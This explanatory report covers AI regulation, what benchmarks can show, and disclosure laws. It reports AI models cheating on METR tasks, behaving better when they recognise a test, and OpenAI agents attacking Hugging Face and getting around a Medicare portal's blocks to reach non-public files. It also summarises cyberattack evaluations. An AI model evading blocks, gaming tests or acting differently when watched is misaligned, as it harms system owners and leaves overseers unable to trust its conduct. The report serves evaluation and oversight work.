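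The EU has a better safeguard because its threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent experts. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Officials can therefore correct misclassifications one model at a time, if they learn of a dangerous model below the threshold early enough. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass any change.

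### Colorado replaces a law it never used

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law against algorithmic discrimination. The law, SB 24-205, relied on an open-ended duty for developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition.

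The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Five senior Democrats pressed for a delay, including the attorney general, whose office would have had to enforce it (KUNC, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, 2026). Legislators met in a special session in August 2025 but could not agree on substantive changes. Government Technology reported that they changed only the effective date, to 30 June 2026.

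Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. xAI argued, among other things, that the law was unconstitutionally vague because legislators had left key terms for the attorney general to define later. Legislators often leave terms open to keep a law adaptable, so this argument could threaten other flexible laws if a court accepted it. On 27 April a judge approved an agreement that suspended enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026).

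Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, both within nine days of introduction. Polis signed it on 14 May.

The new law consists mostly of process rules. Developers have to document their systems. Businesses have to tell people when they use AI in an important decision, and explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them. People can correct false data and ask for a human review. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the law no longer includes the duty of care. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that it also no longer requires risk-management programmes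 or annual impact assessments.

The 2024 law never took effect, so evidence of how it worked cannot have driven this revision. Legislators acted on predictions about its cost while facing a lawsuit and a hostile federal government. xAI's lawsuit alone doesn't explain the change, because a working group convened by the governor had published its own proposal before the company sued, and even some consumer advocates had criticised the original law. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) and thought he had been "a little bit ahead of my time". On the day Polis signed the replacement, he also signed a law requiring state agencies to review their rules every five years. McCray and colleagues found promises of this kind hard to trace.

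The dispute then moved to the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months after the final rules appeared. To reassure businesses, the attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind later enforcement. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

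Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state cannot enforce it yet. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules were adopted to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general must wait until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Colorado has not enforced either version of the law in the two and a half years since the first one passed.

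### Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies write triggers into their own policies too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of danger and committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under this policy in May 2025.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause and centered the policy on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A finding that a model is dangerous is therefore no longer enough to require a pause.

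This revision looks like a response to competition. Anthropic can reasonably argue that if one company pauses, a less careful one might simply take the lead. But competitors were also close behind when Anthropic made the pledge. The company honoured the trigger when it required extra safeguards but withdrew it where it required a halt, which would have been a much greater sacrifice. A legal trigger that applied to every leading developer would largely remove competition as an excuse, at least where the law applied.

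### Which way revisions go

The EU's delay, Colorado's replacement and Anthropic's rewrite all loosened rules before anyone could see their full effects. One likely reason is that a company can estimate the cost of a duty before it begins and knows it will have to pay, while someone whom the duty would save from an unfair rejection in 2027 does not yet know they will benefit and so has no reason to lobby for it.

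Lawmakers seem to need a visible event before they tighten a rule. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models gained political support once millions of people had used ChatGPT, although specialists had explained the problem more than a year earlier. The ban on sexual images followed widespread abuse. McCray and colleagues describe the same pattern in older regulation, where a rule often changes only after it has failed to prevent a highly visible disaster. A few prominent cases cannot prove that flexible rules always loosen more easily than they tighten, and the EPA's reviews moved limits in both directions. But those reviews had a legal deadline, a research budget and outside scientists, and most AI rules have nothing comparable.

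Legislators can also make a rule harder to loosen than to tighten. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the Commission may add a use to the high-risk list if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already on it. To remove a use, the Commission has to show that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. These conditions bind only the Commission, but Parliament and the Council can still change the Act by ordinary legislation, as they did in July 2026 when they postponed the duties for the whole list.

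## What standardised tests and benchmarks can tell a policymaker

A law that restricts any model able to complete half of 50 simulated cyberattacks works only if legislators are right about what that score shows. Most of the evidence-first programme has the same requirement, since a government that revises its rules as results arrive has to know what it can conclude from them.

Basing a policy on a benchmark score requires several assumptions, any of which can be false even when the score is high. Suppose a model solves 80% of a benchmark's hacking problems, and a minister concludes that criminals will soon use it against hospitals. The minister is assuming that the problems are typical of hacking and were scored correctly. The harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including its tools, memory and number of attempts, must also resemble what a criminal would have.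 Skill at set problems must carry over to real hospital networks, where someone may be watching for intruders. Criminals must also be able to get the model and must gain more from it than from the tools they already have.

### Matching the claim to the test

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), suggests that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are so hard that experts with PhDs get only 65% right.

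A high score on GPQA is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about specialised science in general, because the benchmark leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. Some developers claim more broadly that their models have graduate-level reasoning, but Salaudeen and colleagues find little support for this in GPQA scores alone. A developer could support the claim by showing that models with high GPQA scores also do well in real graduate exams and on reasoning problems outside science.

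They recommend checking five kinds of validity:

- Content validity means that the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity means that its results agree with a measure people already have good reason to trust.
- Construct validity means that it measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at taking tests.
- External validity means that the results hold in other settings.
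- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the results, for example whether some groups suffer.

Salaudeen and colleagues would require the developer of an AI system to state which claims its tests support, and why, before anyone deploys the system in a critical field such as healthcare. This process rule would take little effort and make exaggeration easier to spot. They also point out that benchmarks already have legal consequences, since the EU AI Act allows their use in classifying models by risk.

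Many benchmarks give little reason to trust even a narrow claim. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

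Some weaknesses of benchmarks are easy to miss. Many benchmarks reuse human exams, and an exam that bans calculators contains numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

The review may leave out important tests that companies released without peer review, and its reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. But neither problem is likely to explain a figure as low as 16%.

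### A simulated attack on a company

Some tests come much closer to the dangers that governments worry about. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

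In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

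AISI concluded from the first set of results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. A government can use that finding, because many organisations run systems of this kind. AISI did not claim that the model could break into well-defended systems. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

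Test failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary IT systems, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial ones and was weak evidence that power stations and factories were safe from it. The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

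Tests on better-protected systems have since filled part of this gap. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

Standard tests also help policymakers compare models, such as open-weight and closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot withdraw it or reliably keep its safeguards in place. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This gap gives a government a rough idea of how long hospitals and companies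 have to fix their systems before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. AISI considers the results from its simulated networks weaker evidence than those from its larger set of short tasks, because it has only a few networks.

### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview's successes at the attack rose from 3 to 6 within weeks, but ten attempts are too few to establish that it improved, let alone that it became twice as good.

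A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is one method that works well for small samples. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, its centre is (*k* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84), and it extends on each side by 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96) / (*n* + 3.84). The table gives Wilson intervals for AISI's results and for the same proportions in 100 attempts.

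| Successes | Centre | Margin on each side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 35.6% | 24.8 points | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 57.2% | 26.0 points | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 100 | 30.7% | 8.8 points | 22% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 59.6% | 9.4 points | 50% to 69% |

With ten attempts per checkpoint, the two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. If both checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The later checkpoint may well have been better, and its success on Cooling Tower also suggests this, but 6 successes against 3 is weak evidence.

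AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. A full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85, so 84 would cost about $7,000. Newer models may cost several times as much, and testers often have little time before a release. Still, price alone seems a poor reason for a government to base a restriction on ten attempts.

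The same problem affects tests in which nothing goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but a 0% result is weak evidence if it comes from few attempts.

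A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of completing 100 runs without a failure. A perfect record over 100 runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate near 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million tasks. A perfect record over ten runs is compatible with a rate of about 26%, and over 1,000 runs with about 0.3%. These figures assume that the test cases resemble the tasks people will give the model.

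### Faulty questions and remembered answers

More attempts do not help if the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after experts had checked each problem. AI companies widely used it to show how well their models wrote software.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop using the benchmark. Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. These made up 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the automatic checks required details that the instructions never mentioned. In one case, a program failed unless it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description.

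OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on test material. Every model it examined could reproduce a solution or specific wording from some of the problems. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes. Faulty checks can lower a capable model's score and remembered answers can raise it, so an official who sees only the score cannot tell whether to adjust it up or down.

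OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed unstated requirements, or the checks may have accepted incomplete answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories.

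New questions written by experts can contain errors too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a benchmark whose harder problems can take a specialist several days. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. Anyone using the scores should also know that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

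Correcting FrontierMath raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcement. So the flawed version could still have helped an official judge which of two models was better at mathematics. But a legal duty that applied to any model scoring above 50% might have missed a model whose corrected score was above that threshold.

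Epoch AI and OpenAI used AI to help find these errors and, to their credit, published them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI used AI agents to investigate SWE-Bench Pro. A government that wants to put a benchmark into law can therefore ask for an audit first.

### One model with several scores

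ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, and the Standard run cost about $26,000.

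Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this was 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The harness, which is the software around the model, affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. OpenAI had already noticed this effect when testing the older GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

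Many news outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

To compare companies' models, testers should use the same harness for all of them. But if a government wants to know what a determined attacker could do with a model, the model's highest score with any harness is more relevant, because the attacker can use whatever harness works best. A testing institute that always used a plain harness would produce consistent results but could underestimate every model's danger.

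How testers score a result can matter just as much. METR, a research non-profit, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
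|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, because METR had little data left after it discarded the attempts that involved cheating. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. If a law applied stricter duties to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be covered under two of the estimates and exempt under the third.

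There are good reasons for each way of treating cheating. An employer who wants work done properly should count it as failure. A regulator who worries about models that get round restrictions might learn more from how often Sol cheated than from its time horizon. Legislators would need to choose a treatment before they saw the result, because afterwards each side would argue for whichever suited it.

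### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. This can happen within months. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, Astra had a nearly perfect score with the more favourable harness. OpenAI said that Astra had also saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, scoring 98%.

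A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has passed a threshold, so a law with a low threshold may keep working. But it cannot show how far past the threshold the model is, which is a serious limitation if officials want to know whether a new model is slightly or much more dangerous than the last one.

AISI has run into this limit with its short hacking tasks, which it uses to make its own estimates of models' time horizons at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that cap partly because scores without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

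These estimates still help with planning, but small differences in the doubling time compound. In November 2025 AISI's estimate had been eight months. At that rate, the length of task a model can handle grows eightfold in two years, compared with about 34-fold at 4.7 months. Either figure is a good reason to improve cyber defences soon, but a legislator should not use either to predict when models will reach a particular level of danger.

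AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months. The trend is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any one recent model. AISI is now building harder simulations with active defences, which should allow its tests to measure further improvement again.

### Models that recognise a test

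Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

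A good test result may partly reflect the model's belief that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning showed that they thought they were in a test. Removing that awareness made covert actions more common.

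The problem seems to be getting worse. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research saw no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of the model. But the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments. Apollo was right to be cautious, though this left Anthropic and the public with less independent evidence about a new model.

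Evaluation awareness undermines some tests more than others. A model cannot fake an ability it lacks, so when Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network, it showed that it was able to do so. Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly. Tests of good behaviour are the most vulnerable, because they are meant to detect models that behave well only when watched. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and report how often a model mentions being in a test, but a model may notice without mentioning it.

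### A benchmark and a trial with people

A written test, like the virology one on which OpenAI's o3 beat most experts, cannot show whether a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers have to study people to find that out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 novices tried a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use language models, and the other relied on the internet.

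The main outcome did not differ significantly between the groups. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, and the upper end would mean that AI doubled the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, although this difference was not statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models did not substantially increase completion of the full procedure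 but may have given a modest benefit.

The trial gives officials good reason to doubt that a high benchmark score translates directly into help for a novice. But it used models from mid-2025. Newer models were available by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, and by that autumn the tested models were well behind the frontier. A minister should therefore not cite the trial as evidence that a model released in September 2026 is safe.

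Testers can run a benchmark on every new model within days, but it leaves out the person using the model. A trial measures what people achieve with a model, but it takes months, and the models may be obsolete by the time it ends. A government could use trials to check its benchmarks. If it ran a trial every year, it could see whether people with higher-scoring models did better in the laboratory, and then give more or less weight to the scores of models released between trials.

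### Choosing the question and writing the protocol

A standard test can show a policymaker which of two models does better on the same tasks and roughly how fast an ability is improving across the industry. It can also show whether a model has at least a certain ability, and AISI's simulated attack is good evidence of this kind. With enough attempts, a test can show whether a safeguard stops the particular attacks that testers try.

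Tests are much worse at proving that a danger is absent than that it is present, because a better harness or a more cooperative model might have produced a different result. Tests alone also cannot establish the probability of a disaster, which depends on who obtains the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. A regulator can combine test results with other evidence to estimate that probability, but should not present a benchmark score as that estimate.

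If a legal duty depends on a test, the protocol has to fix certain choices before anyone sees the results:

- **The claim.** Testers should state which claim the test will support and why, as Salaudeen and colleagues would require of developers. The protocol should also set the score that counts as a pass.
- **The model.** Testers should identify the exact version and say which safeguards were on. Epoch AI traced part of a public disagreement about Mythos Preview to this. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking, while others were discussing the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected users.
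- **The harness.** The protocol should set the tools, memory, token limit and instructions. For FrontierMath, Epoch publishes its full prompt, along with a limit of a million tokens and the point at which a model has to answer.
- **The scoring.** This includes how to treat cheating, refusals and technical faults.
- **The number of attempts.** It should be large enough to detect the difference that would change the decision.
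- **The tasks.** Some should stay secret so that developers cannot train on them, and independent experts should check them for errors.

Testers should report the results of every attempt, including discarded ones, with a margin of uncertainty. They should also report any sign that the model recognised the test, and any errors they found in the tasks. If they correct the tasks, they should keep the old version available and rescore earlier models on the corrected version. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test.

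A fixed protocol will gradually understate what models can do, as developers find better harnesses and users can afford more tokens. Regulators can reduce this problem by running two tests. One would keep the same settings for years so that results remain comparable, and the other would let testers get the best performance they can. AISI already does something similar when it limits models to 2.5 million tokens to track the trend, and gives them up to 100 million to see how far they can get through a simulated network.

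## What developers disclose, and who checks it

The public learns little from a careful test if the developer publishes only the score. Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from its system card, the developer's own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Until recently, developers decided what to put in it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some disclosure, and Illinois will also make large developers hire an outside auditor.

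### What a red-teaming report should contain

If a system card states only that outside experts red-teamed a model and found no serious problems, readers can't tell how thorough the testing was. The experts could have been virologists who spent three months with the safeguards switched off, or contractors who spent an afternoon with the public chatbot.

A model card should say who tested the model, because a specialist in hacking may not recognise a dangerous answer about chemistry. It should also identify the version they tested, since developers often keep training a model after the testers have finished. And it should describe the testers' access, including whether they could switch off the safeguards or read the model's reasoning.

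A system card could describe a short search for flaws and a long one in the same words, even though finding nothing in the long search is much stronger evidence that there is no flaw. Suppose a flaw takes an expert 40 hours to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up in any hour of searching. A team with 10 hours has a 22% chance of finding it, and a team with 100 hours has a 92% chance. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the flaw existed should lower that to 44% if the 10-hour search found nothing, or to 8% if the 100-hour search found nothing.

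Readers also need to know what the testers were looking for. A team that spent its time asking for help with weapons might never notice that the model conceals its own mistakes. For each serious finding, the developer should state in the card what it changed and whether the testers tried again, because a fix may block only the exact wording they used. The developer can give regulators this information without revealing the method to attackers. For example, it could report that testers got past the chemistry filter in 4 of 50 attempts before the fix and in none of 50 afterwards.

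Finally, the card should list what the testers are not allowed to publish. Some secrecy is sensible, but if the developer could veto bad results, the published results are a biased sample.

Apollo Research's inconclusive test of Claude Opus 4.6, mentioned in the previous section, is a useful case to check against this list. Apollo was looking for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Anthropic released the model and its system card in February 2026.

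| What a reader needs to know | The card's account of Apollo's work |
|---|---|
| Who tested | Apollo Research, an outside organisation |
| Which version | Early versions, not the released model |
| Time and access | Access from late January, less than two weeks before release |
| What they sought | Signs of misalignment |
| What they found | Nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it was in a test |
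| What the developer fixed | No fix reported from this work |
| What they may not publish | Not stated |

An outsider can infer that Anthropic let Apollo, an independent group, examine the model before release, and that Apollo could not reach a conclusion in the time it had. In the card, Anthropic warns readers not to treat the work as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since it could have reported only that Apollo saw nothing egregious.

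But an outsider cannot infer from this account that the released model was well behaved. They also cannot tell whether Apollo would have been free to publish a damning result, or whether Anthropic considered postponing the release until Apollo could run the longer experiments it thought necessary. The card also describes many tests that Anthropic ran itself. Those tests may be good, but the reader has to take the company's word for them.

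### Disclosure across the industry

A good system card from one company is little evidence of how much other companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project by Stanford researchers and others that scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. Its indicators cover how a company built a model, what the model can do and how people use it.

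The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in 2025, but changes in method make these figures harder to compare than they look. For the first edition, the researchers gathered public information on ten companies and let them dispute the scores. For the second, 14 companies submitted reports, some of which contained facts they had never published, so part of the rise came from the researchers asking companies for information. The 2025 edition added harder questions about training data, usage and monitoring, and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These changes probably explain some of the fall, but an average of 40 is still poor.

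Companies' scores varied widely, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, with the biggest frontier developers in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release. The last of these is a serious gap for anyone who wants to revise rules as evidence arrives.

The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by carefully documenting a dangerous model. Still, the jump in 2024 suggests companies will prepare and release more information when somebody asks them all the same questions and publishes the answers side by side. It also suggests they may stop when attention fades, which is one reason to require answers by law.

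### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Both address catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely similar to the other two.

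SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they explain how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about the risk. For each new model, they must also issue a transparency report with a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

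The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines and methods of checking compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026; Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
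| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties under these laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out lawsuits by private citizens, while in California an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

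There is still little evidence on compliance with SB 53. Published frameworks are easy to check for. OpenAI, for example, has published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on incident reporting, security and advice from external experts. It is much harder to see whether companies follow their frameworks.

In the best-known dispute so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI itself treated as highly capable at hacking. The group read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring extra safeguards against misalignment for any such model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

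SB 53, like the vetoed SB 1047, lets a developer write the commitments it must keep. A developer that writes a vague framework is less likely to break it than one that makes precise commitments, so the law may reward vagueness.

A company can also change its promise. Illinois requires a developer to publish any important change to its framework within 30 days and to justify it, but does not forbid changes that lower protection. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause would have been lawful under such a rule as long as the company gave its reasons. With disclosure, critics can see what changed and when, but they have no way to reverse it.

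### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows how incident reporting can fail at almost every step. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicines. The agent tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

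ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more upset about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises documents that the government later gave to parliament, from which the delay can be divided into stages.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days |
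| From that record to an email to the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the intrusion when it happened. The company found it only because it searched billions of past agent runs for misbehaviour after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI find the intrusion sooner, because the deadlines in such laws run from when the developer learns of the incident. Poor monitoring therefore gives a developer more time before it must report. Lawmakers who want early warnings need to require monitoring as well as reports.

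A deadline could have shortened the second stage. OpenAI wrote on 10 September, and told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". If the deadlines had run from 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August under Illinois's 72-hour limit and on 27 August under California's 15-day limit.

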